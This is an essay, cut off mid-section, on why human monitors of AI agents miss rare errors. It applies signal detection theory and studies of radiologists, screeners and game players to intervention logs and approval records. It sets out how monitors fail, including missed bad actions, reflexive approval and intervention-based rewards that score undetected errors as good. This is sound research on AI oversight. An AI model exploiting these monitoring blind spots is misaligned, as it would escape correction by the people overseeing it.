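# Why human monitors miss rare errors, and what this means for overseeing an improving AI agent

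## Human monitors, rare errors and approval records

A human monitor is a person who watches what an AI agent does and can stop or correct it. Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 of an agent's actions, stops 80 and lets the rest pass. After the developer trains the agent further, the same person reviews another 10,000 actions and stops only 20. The drop could come from the agent making fewer errors, the monitor missing more of them, or both.

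The number of stops isn't enough to determine whether the agent improved, or by how much, because different catch rates can produce the same log. An action counts as bad here if the monitor should have stopped it, whether or not they did. We assume for now that every stop was right and that the monitor caught 80% of the bad actions in the first batch, so the 80 stops mean that batch held 100 bad actions. The second batch had 20 stops. If the catch rate was still 80%, that batch held 25 bad actions, and errors fell exactly as fast as stops. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the second batch held 50 bad actions. Errors then fell by half rather than three quarters, and the number of bad actions that got through rose from 20 to 30. If the catch rate fell to 20%, the second batch held 100 bad actions, and the agent did not improve at all.

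People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. An agent's errors become rarer as it improves, so human monitors may catch a smaller share of them.

Companies already cite falling intervention counts when they describe their agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its staff went from 5.4 interventions per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Success on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which is a good reason to think that the agent improved. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and neither figure measures the share of bad actions that the staff let through.

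### How an agent learns from a person who can intervene

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so some developers take it from a person's interventions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes about the simplest way to do this. A person watches a robot, takes over when it does something wrong, and can hand control back after steering for a few steps. The step just before the takeover gets a reward of −1, and steps without an intervention get 0. Training favours whatever behaviour leads to the fewest interventions.

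The method doesn't require the person to be good at the task. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas a car that learns to avoid interventions has an incentive to avoid such situations. But the method does require that people tend to intervene when the agent acts badly. The highest possible reward is zero, so a bad action that the monitor misses earns as much as a good one. In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues replaced the person with a program that intervenes with a fixed probability, for example 95%, whenever the agent's action is worse than the expert's by a set margin. That probability stays the same however rare such actions become, but we can't assume the same of a human monitor.

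We can call it silent approval when an action is treated as acceptable because nobody intervened. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues trained a driving robot on the rule that, by not intervening, the expert has "implicitly labeled those actions as good enough". Their model assumes that the expert notices every error, taking over as soon as the robot leaves the region of acceptable behaviour and never before. This is a reasonable simplification for a short session in which the car visibly skids towards the edge of a track. It is a strong assumption over thousands of uneventful actions, because a person who doesn't intervene may have been looking elsewhere.

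Explicit approval requires the person to do something before the action goes ahead, such as clicking "allow" or signing off on a plan. This should be better evidence, since the person had the case in front of them, but how much better depends on how carefully they reviewed it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it submits. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show careless review. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and paid testers in its experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

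Human monitors can also miss errors when they actively check for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing coding agents, the 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied.

The mix of the two kinds of approval also changes over time. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check of each action the default for new sessions on several of its plans.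 Anyone who uses a log spanning such a change as evidence needs to know which approvals came from a click, which from silence and which from a classifier, because they mean quite different things.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording separately whether a person intervened to prevent harm, supply a correction for the agent to learn from, audit an outcome or authorise a change. Otherwise a developer can count the same intervention as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence about the agent's autonomy. In the paper's example, a robot's grip starts to slip and a person completes the lift. If the developer credits the whole sequence as a success, training can reinforce the bad grip.

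### Four outcomes

A decision about whether something is present has four possible outcomes. Here they are for the first batch of 10,000 actions, still assuming that no stop was a mistake.

| | Monitor stops the action | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad action** | Hit: 80 | Miss: 20 |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm: 0 | Correct rejection: 9,900 |

Prevalence is the share of all actions that are bad, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of bad actions that the monitor lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The catch rate is the remaining 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor wrongly stops, here 0 out of 9,900.

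The miss rate is easily confused with contamination, the share of approved actions that are bad. In this batch, 20 of the 9,920 approved actions were bad, so contamination is 0.2%. An approval record can therefore be 99.8% clean even when the monitor misses a fifth of the bad actions.

The record contains only the two column totals, 80 and 9,920. To fill in the rows, somebody has to find out which actions were bad, and usually nothing prompts them to check the approved ones. Radiology has the same problem. A patient whose cancer the radiologist missed may leave the clinic and never come to the attention of anyone studying errors, as Wolfe (2016) observes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

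We also can't assume that every stop was right. If the monitor wrongly stops 0.2% of harmless actions, that comes to about 20 stops per 10,000, as many as in the whole second batch. People also sometimes intervene without judging an action to be wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users having enough help to go on alone. When real errors are rare, such stops can make up a large part of the count.

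### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Each action looks more or less suspicious to the monitor, so it can be placed on a line from innocent on the left to alarming on the right. Harmless actions form a bell curve towards the left, and bad actions form another further to the right. The curves overlap because a few harmless actions look odd and some bad actions look like routine work. The monitor picks a cut-off on the line and stops everything to the right of it. Bad actions to the left of the cut-off are misses, and harmless actions to the right are false alarms.

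Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It depends on how different bad actions look and on how well the monitor can see the difference. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A higher c means that the monitor wants more evidence before stepping in. If both curves have the same width, one can calculate the two quantities from the hit rate H (the same thing as the catch rate) and the false alarm rate F:

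d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Wolfe warns that "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate in medical papers but d′ in psychology.

Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The following table shows this for a monitor with a fairly good d′ of 3 who watches 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad. Only the criterion changes from row to row.

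| Criterion c | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Total stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7 | 661 | 754 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.62% | 31 | 61 | 130 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.13% | 50 | 13 | 63 |

The agent is equally bad in all three rows, and the monitor is equally able to tell good actions from bad, but the number of stops falls by more than 90% from the top row to the bottom. A developer who looked only at the stops might conclude that the agent had improved greatly. A monitor would tend to drift down the table because at the top they make seven needless stops for every useful one, and few people, or their colleagues, would put up with that for long.

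A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker can catch every error by rejecting everything, if false alarms carry no penalty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, argues that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so it should also include true but surprising statements that people should accept.

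*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a drop in catch rate can also come from either d′ or c. A fall in d′ increases false alarms, while a rise in c reduces them. False alarms could therefore show which one changed, but people watching for rare events often raise so few that the number has no room to fall, and the two explanations become indistinguishable. Someone who monitors a mostly well-behaved agent is likely to be in that position.

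### Watching an agent as a detection task

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this theory to people who watch machines in automated factories, on flight decks and in power plant control rooms. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe AI oversight in the same way, with the overseer collecting cues about what the system is doing until the evidence is strong enough to warrant stepping in. The theory seems to fit well because the monitor has imperfect evidence about each action and must either stop it or let it go, and both choices can be wrong. Better cues and training should raise d′, while the perceived drawbacks of interrupting should affect c.

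Oversight depends partly on which cues people respond to. In *Q-OIL* (2026), the eight people who supervised a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled. An agent that progresses quickly towards the wrong result doesn't give that cue.

Most of the research on rare targets, however, concerns people who search still images, whereas an agent's actions unfold in time. An X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, but a live agent keeps acting, and Gaube and colleagues note that the time between a cue and the failure limits what an overseer can do. A stop also doesn't show exactly which action caused it. Spencer and colleagues therefore label the last stretch before a takeover as bad, and they have to choose how long that stretch is. If it is too short, the beginning of the mistake counts as approved, and if it is too long, harmless steps count as errors. A request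 for permission is more like an X-ray, since the agent waits for an answer. Results from image search may well carry over better to explicit approval than to silent approval.

The other difference is that people often disagree about what counts as bad. Standard signal detection theory sorts events into two categories that do not overlap, signal and noise. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) questioned this and proposed a version in which an event can belong to both categories to some degree. Wolfe says it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious, but there is usually a fact about whether the patient has cancer. There may be no comparable fact about whether an agent's reply was unfair, or whether it should have asked before it deleted a file. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based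 Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) extends the signal detection approach to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and with unfairness people dispute the standard itself.

The miss rate depends on the standard used to decide which actions are bad. Suppose a stricter reviewer goes through the first batch of 10,000 actions and finds 150 bad ones where the developer had counted 100. The monitor still made 80 correct stops, but its miss rate is now 47% instead of 20%, even though it did nothing differently. Miss rates from two batches are therefore comparable only if reviewers applied the same written standard to both.

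## How much more people miss when targets are rare

Psychologists knew by the late 1960s that people overlook rare signals when the signals are brief, such as an odd tone in a long series. Attention wanders, and a brief signal may be gone by the time it returns. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether people also miss rare items when the picture they are searching stays in view until they answer.

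The observers, who were not professional searchers, looked at pictures and decided whether each one contained a tool. Each picture showed a jumble of overlapping objects on a noisy background, much like an X-ray of a suitcase. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When 10% of the pictures contained a tool, the miss rate was between the two. False alarms became less common as tools became rarer.

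Measuring the miss rate for rare targets takes many searches. According to Wolfe, the low-prevalence condition had 2,000 pictures, compared with a few hundred at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, 2,000 pictures contain only 20 tools (or 40 at the 2% given in Wolfe's review). One person's miss rate is therefore a rough estimate, and the average across observers is more reliable.

When targets are rare, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. At 50% prevalence, 1,000 pictures include 500 tools, and a person who misses 7% of them overlooks 35. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 pictures include 10 tools, and a person who misses 30% of them overlooks 3. The total number of misses rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than prevalence shrinks, and here prevalence fell fiftyfold while the miss rate roughly quadrupled.

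However, the number of tools found falls by a factor of 66, from 465 to 7, while the tools become only 50 times rarer. With these catch rates, a record of stops would overstate an agent's improvement by about a third. That error is modest next to a fiftyfold improvement but would matter a great deal if the true improvement were small.

### Screeners and radiologists

Trained airport screeners, who have more at stake than volunteers in a psychology experiment, also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new screeners as part of their final evaluation after training. The screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags, as Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes. In the first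 three sets and the last one, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat. In the fourth set, half of them did, and the screeners caught a larger share of the threats.

In the fourth set, unlike in the first three, the screeners also learned after each bag whether they had been right, and by then they had practised on three sets. They did better on the last set than on the first three, although threats were rare again. The burst of threats may have had a lasting effect, as the researchers hoped, or the screeners may have been improving with practice. The study is decent evidence that training does not make people immune to the effect of prevalence, but it can't show how much of the gap was due to prevalence.

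A study of breast cancer screening comes closer to isolating the effect of prevalence, because radiologists read the same cases at two levels of it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, selected 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Over nine months they slipped these cases, under fictitious names, into the normal work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. About 0.3% of the mammograms in that clinic normally showed cancer, and the test cases raised the figure to only about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, who learned it was a test only when trying to file a final abnormal report. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

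In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In the laboratory session, the six radiologists missed 12% on average, excluding cases that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic. Most of the cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The 30% is imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%, which is still clearly above 12%.

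The bigger problem is that the comparison changes the setting as well as the prevalence. Radiologists might read more carefully when they know that researchers are checking them. Evans and colleagues think this unlikely, because motivation should be higher when the patients seem real. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) provide some independent support for this view in *The "laboratory" effect*. They compared readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory, and found that radiologists performed better in the clinic. That result concerns overall performance rather than misses alone, so it weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

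A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run. Radiologists in a real screening clinic would notice at once if half of the cases showed cancer. In the laboratory, they would have to read thousands of normal mammograms to reproduce a prevalence near 1%.

We can put the error rates from this study into the formulas for sensitivity and criterion:

| | Clinic, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
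|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists' criterion was stricter in the clinic, as expected, but their d′ was also lower. If d′ had stayed at 1.79, a criterion strict enough to miss 30% of the cancers would have reduced false alarms to about 10%. Instead, the radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases, a rate Evans and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from the 27% in the laboratory. So the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic without a clear reduction in false alarms.

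I wouldn't be accurate to read much into the lower d′, though.

Both columns average over readers with different criteria, which makes d′ look lower than it is. The 14 readers in the clinic may have differed more in their criteria than the six in the laboratory.

Breast screening misses 20–30% of cancers, according to published estimates, and Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of these misses. That is consistent with this study, in which the miss rate more than halved when cancer was common, but 50 fairly subtle cancers at one hospital are limited evidence for such a broad estimate. Wolfe also reports a similar pattern among cytologists, the specialists who read cervical cancer tests.

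### Laboratory studies that found no effect

Ten years before the mammography study, Gur, Rockette and colleagues looked for a prevalence effect among radiologists in the laboratory and found little or none (*Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, 2003). According to the grant database Grantome, the plan for the research grant that led to the paper was to compare prevalences from about 33% down to about 2%.

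The most likely reason for the different result is the measure they used. They tested whether prevalence changed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC measures how well a reader ranks cases, and it doesn't depend on where the reader draws the line between "follow up" and "send home".

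Suppose a radiologist rates cases from 0 to 100 and follows up everything above 60. When disease becomes rare, the radiologist grows more cautious about flagging it and takes 20 points off every rating. Every diseased case that ranked above a healthy one still does, so AUC stays the same. But patients whose cases would have scored between 60 and 80, including those with cancer, are no longer followed up.

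AUC can therefore stay the same while misses rise sharply. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's group reanalysed the 2003 data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. The two sets of results may not conflict.

The narrower range of prevalence could also have contributed. The plan had no 50% condition, so the contrast was smaller than in the other studies. This explanation seems weaker, though, because a drop from 33% to 2% is still large.

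In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups and gave each group a different expectation of how common abnormalities would be. All of them read the same 30 chest X-rays, of which 15 were abnormal. According to a trade report, Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the study found no evidence that expectation affected the experts' interpretative skills. But because half of the images were abnormal, radiologists who expected few abnormalities may soon have stopped believing that they were rare. The study also used the same kind of analysis as Gur's, which might not have detected a change in criterion alone.

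The effect also seems to occur with medical images. In a laboratory study by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, participants missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare.

### Items that almost never appear

Researchers can't easily study targets much rarer than 1% with paid volunteers, but the popular phone game Airport Scanner provides enough searches. Players look through X-rays of luggage for illegal items, some of which appear far more often than others. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*.

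The game had 78 illegal items, and 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players missed these 30 items 73% of the time, compared with 8% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

If a monitor's catch rate fell that far while an agent's errors became ten times rarer, the monitor's stops would become 34 times rarer.

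Mitroff and Biggs also found that a logarithmic curve fit the relation between frequency and detection very well, with an adjusted R² of 0.92, so differences in frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A drop in frequency from 1% to 0.1% therefore lowers detection about as much as a drop from 10% to 1%.

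Still, the rare items could have been harder to find for reasons other than rarity. In the 2005 experiment, the targets were tools whether they were common or rare. In the game, each item has its own frequency, so comparing rare with common items also means comparing different objects. Some objects are smaller than others, or look more like ordinary luggage. These differences should partly average out across 30 rare items, but not if the designers deliberately made the rare items hard to spot or kept them for the more difficult bags. The curve's close fit doesn't rule this out, because the curve would also fit well if the rarer items were harder to spot for these other reasons.

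Unfamiliarity is probably the most important alternative explanation. An item that appears in 0.15% of bags turns up about once in 670. Many players who came across one may never have seen it before, and some may not have known it was illegal. Looking straight at an object without recognising it as a threat is a different problem from missing a familiar object because it was unexpected. Researchers could separate the two by teaching every player what all the items look like, then randomly assigning the item frequencies separately for each player.

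The distinction between rare and unfamiliar targets matters less to someone monitoring an agent than to a psychologist. An agent's rarest errors will often be unfamiliar too, and the monitor misses them either way. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because training can teach people to recognise unfamiliar errors.

The game also shows that one kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. Mitroff says players seemed to adjust to the frequency of each item and gave low priority to those that hardly ever appeared. Similarly, about 0.5% of mammography cases contain cancer, but fewer than 0.05% contain architectural distortion, one particular sign of it. Some of an agent's errors may also be much rarer than others. If 1% of its actions are bad and most of those are formatting mistakes, a monitor could have a good overall catch rate and still miss most of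 the few actions that delete data.

### The average across studies

The most complete summary of the laboratory evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (July 2026), a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Caruso, Fox and colleagues screened 1,948 articles and included 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). Of the studies described above, the meta-analysis includes only the mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues and the study of cytologists, so it is largely separate evidence.

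Caruso and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The average g for the criterion was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). It is negative because they subtracted the low-prevalence criterion from the medium one, and it means that people wanted more evidence before reporting a rare target. The effect is very large by the standards of psychology. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets was more cautious than about 96% of people searching for more common ones.

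g measures the shift relative to how much people's criteria differ, so it doesn't give a miss rate by itself. A monitor with a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) misses 6.7% of bad actions. If the standard deviation of people's criteria is 0.3, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations moves c to 0.54 and raises the miss rate to 17%. If it is 0.5, the same shift moves c to 0.9 and raises the miss rate to 27%. Caruso and colleagues note that in individual studies miss rates have risen from about 10% to 30–40% or more.

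Sensitivity did not change reliably (average g = 0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). It may still fall slightly at low prevalence, but by much less than the criterion changes.

The size of the shift varied a lot between studies. Caruso and colleagues calculated that 95% of future studies should find a criterion shift between −3.50 and −0.10. They stress that this whole range is negative, so we should expect some shift towards caution almost everywhere. But its upper end is close to zero, so in some tasks the effect may be too small to matter. A developer can't assume that the average applies to a particular review task.

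Telling people after every trial whether they had been right was one of two features of the studies that helped to explain the variation. The shift was larger with this feedback, by 0.97 on the scale of g, although the confidence interval for the difference was wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with such feedback may overestimate the effect in workplaces that lack it. This caveat probably applies to people who approve an agent's actions, because they seldom find out straight away whether each approval was right. Summaries of performance after a whole block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates for these came from one publication.

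The shift also grew with the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 for every percentage point. The gaps ran from 25 to 48 points, so the shift would be about 1.2 larger at the largest gap than at the smallest. People therefore seem to become more cautious gradually as targets get rarer, and are unlikely to have one mode for common targets and another for rare ones.

Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices, which agrees with the results from screeners and radiologists. Neither the type of image nor time limits made a reliable difference, though the data on searches for simple shapes were too limited to support a comparison.

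The average shift of −1.80 could well be an overestimate. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a pattern that was significant on Egger's test (p = 0.013). This can happen when small studies get published only if their results are striking. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies' tasks are a more likely explanation, and they point out that unpublished null results could hardly reverse an effect this large. The second point is a convincing reason to trust the direction of the shift, but missing results could still have inflated its average size. The analysis included only published, peer-reviewed work in English, and it covered fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met the criteria, because the others did not report enough data.

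### Below one in a hundred

Most low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had a target prevalence between 2% and 5%. Few studies went below 1%. The largest difference in prevalence between conditions was 48 percentage points, for example 50% versus 2%. If an agent makes one error in 10,000 actions, the prevalence of errors is 0.01%, 200 times lower than 2%.

The two published curves give different estimates for a drop in target frequency from 2% to 0.01%. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relation between the criterion shift and the gap in percentage points. This drop widens the gap by only about 2 points, so the extra shift on their line is tiny, about 0.1. On the logarithmic curve of Mitroff and Biggs, the same drop covers more than two tenfold decreases in frequency, each of which greatly lowers the detection rate.

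Neither curve is reliable at such low prevalences. The straight line comes from studies that rarely tested prevalences this low, and within the 2–5% range it would be hard to distinguish a straight line from a curve that bends sharply near zero. The logarithmic curve comes from a game in which rarer targets may also be harder and less familiar, and if extended far enough, it predicts detection rates below zero.

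A direct test would need 200,000 trials per person to show each one just 20 targets at a prevalence of 0.01%, which is about 280 hours of searching at five seconds per trial. Any miss rate that a developer assumes for errors this rare is therefore an extrapolation, and the published data are compatible with anything from a slight further rise in the miss rate to a monitor who misses nearly every error.

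## Why the miss rate rises, and when it does not

A monitor who only wanted to be right as often as possible would also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose an agent is about to run a command that looks slightly suspicious. If half of the agent's commands are bad, this one probably is too, and the monitor should stop it. If only one in a hundred is bad, this one is more likely to be one of the many harmless commands that look odd, and the monitor will usually be right to let it pass.

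### The cut-off that minimises expected cost

The general rule goes back to Green and Swets, who wrote the standard text on signal detection theory in 1966. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given appearance is among bad actions than among harmless ones. A monitor minimises expected cost by stopping an action whenever the probability that it is bad, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the cost of a false alarm. If p is the prevalence of bad actions, this means stopping every action whose likelihood ratio is above

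cut-off = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If the bell curves for harmless and bad actions have the same width, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of this cut-off divided by d′. Here are the results for a monitor with a d′ of 2.5:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
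| 1% | 1 | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 99 | −1.84 | 0.1% | 72% |

If missing a bad action and wrongly stopping a good one are equally bad, the best miss rate rises from 11% at 50% prevalence to 72% at 1%. At 1% prevalence, a monitor who misses 72% of bad actions still makes few mistakes overall. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad, they miss 72 and wrongly stop 10. With c at 0, they would miss only 11 but wrongly stop 1,046.

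However, most people think that letting an agent delete a customer's data is worse than interrupting it for nothing. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors in the formula cancel out at 1% prevalence, so the best criterion is again 0 and the miss rate is again 11%. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99, the mistakes of the monitor who misses 72 bad actions add up to 7,138, compared with 2,135 for the one who misses 11.

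A monitor who cares this much about misses should still respond to prevalence. If they had always treated a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, at 50% prevalence they would have stopped everything that wasn't plainly innocent and missed only 0.1% of bad actions. As prevalence fell to 1%, their best criterion would rise by 1.84, the same amount as when misses and false alarms are equally bad, and their miss rate would rise to 11%.

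So the low-prevalence effect is rational in the sense that anyone who minimises expected loss will miss a larger share of bad actions as they become rarer. It is an error when the monitor demands stronger evidence than the actual harm from misses and false alarms justifies. That can happen even when the monitor is attentive, for example if needless interruptions annoy the monitor's colleagues today while a missed error harms a stranger next month.

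Keeping the miss rate down also becomes harder as an agent improves. If one action in 10,000 is bad, and a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, this monitor does best by letting 99% of the bad actions through. To keep the miss rate at 11%, the monitor would have to treat a miss as 9,999 times as harmful as a false alarm, and would stop more than 1,000 harmless actions for every bad one they caught.

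*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) lets us compare real people with this ideal. Participants watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each one showed a hazard that required an immediate response. After each clip they learned only whether they had been correct, so a miss and a false alarm counted the same. Their average d′ was 2.3 at 50% prevalence and 2.5 at 4%.

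| Prevalence of hazards | Best miss rate at d′ = 2.5, equal costs | Participants' miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 18% |
| 10% | 36% | 37% |
| 4% | 51% | 40% |
| 1% | 72% | 57% |

The participants moved in the same direction as the ideal observer, but not as far. The 57% is a rough figure, because each of the 32 people in that condition saw only five hazards. Still, they don't seem to have been too cautious about reporting hazards if their aim was to be right as often as possible. Real drivers have a different aim, and the same criterion would be a serious error on the road, because braking for nothing is usually much less harmful than hitting a pedestrian.

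People probably don't choose this criterion deliberately. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of the participants in the 10% and 1% conditions about the low-prevalence effect and told them to look out for the rare hazards. This made no detectable difference. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn the shift implicitly rather than adopt it as a strategy.

### Ending the search too early

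The formula treats each case as a single impression. But someone who checks an X-ray of a suitcase, or a long change to a program, looks at one part after another and has to decide when to stop. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence therefore affects both the criterion people apply to each item and their quitting threshold, which is how long they search before answering that nothing is there.

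Wolfe and Van Wert wanted to rule out the simpler explanation that people answer "absent" so often that they start to rush it. If so, people should also rush the answer "present" when nearly every bag contains a target. In a simulated baggage search with targets in 98% of the bags, participants raised more false alarms, but their "present" answers were no faster than usual. They took much longer to answer "absent", as if they kept looking for something they were almost sure was there.

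In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. Participants' criterion and their response times for "absent" answers followed the wave, but their d′ and their response times for "present" answers did not. A model with only one overall criterion doesn't account for this pattern.

Both changes add to the miss rate. Suppose a person checks 90% of a picture before giving up and recognises 90% of the targets they look at. They miss 19% of the targets, because they never look at 10% and dismiss another 9%. If targets become rare, the person might check only 70% of the picture and recognise 80% of the targets they look at. They would then miss 44%, because they would never look at 30% and would dismiss another 14%.

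Quitting early can also be rational. Searching longer can help only if a target is present, and at the start of a search that is 50 times less likely at 1% prevalence than at 50%.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of miss apart by recording where people look. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an experiment by Peltier and Becker with 10% prevalence, people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed. If the same is true of people who review code, teaching them to recognise more kinds of error would help only a little, because most of the errors they miss would be in lines they never read.

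However, quitting early can't explain every case. People couldn't cut short the road clips, which lasted a third of a second, yet they missed more than twice as many hazards at 4% prevalence as at 50%. Becker and colleagues tested this more directly with a display that never stops.

In their first experiment, 193 people searched for a T or an L among similar shapes. One group saw a series of still pictures, each with 24 shapes, for six seconds each. The other group watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. This second group never answered "absent", so they could not do so too early. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. If quitting early were the main cause of the prevalence effect, the effect should have been much smaller in the moving display, but Becker and colleagues found no reliable difference between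 the displays. Averaged over both displays, people found 48% of the targets at the higher prevalence and 44% at the lower one.

In a second experiment, everyone searched for both letters at once. One letter appeared in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%, so half of all periods contained a target and people had no reason to search less thoroughly overall. They still found a smaller share of the rare letters (37%) than of the common ones (41%).

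Becker and colleagues think an activation threshold explains these results better. In an older model by Chun and Wolfe, people first take in the whole scene at once, and each item attracts their attention according to how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. They then inspect only the items above a certain level of attraction, the activation threshold. If this threshold rises when targets are rare, more targets go uninspected. A higher threshold could also explain why people answer "absent" sooner in still pictures. They have fewer items to inspect, so they finish searching earlier, and what looks like a lower quitting threshold may be a side effect of the higher activation threshold.

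These experiments are good evidence that people can miss more targets when targets are rare, even without quitting early. The evidence for the activation threshold is weaker, because Becker and colleagues didn't track eye movements, and people who inspected every item but demanded more evidence before reporting a target could have produced the same results. The main reason to doubt this alternative is that people in Peltier and Becker's experiment never looked at most of the targets they missed. But that experiment used still images. The effect was also only about five percentage points, in a task where people missed more than half of the targets anyway.

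People may also have searched the moving display differently. They spotted most of the drifting targets near the upper centre of the screen, which suggests that they kept their eyes in one place and waited for shapes to pass. Someone watching an agent's actions scroll by might do the same, in which case their chance of catching an error could depend on where it appears on the screen.

### Answers given in haste

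People may see some of the targets they are recorded as missing. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people often notice a rare target just after they have pressed the wrong key.

Twenty people looked for a tool in pictures of 3 to 18 everyday objects. Half of them could press an extra key during the next picture to reverse their last answer.

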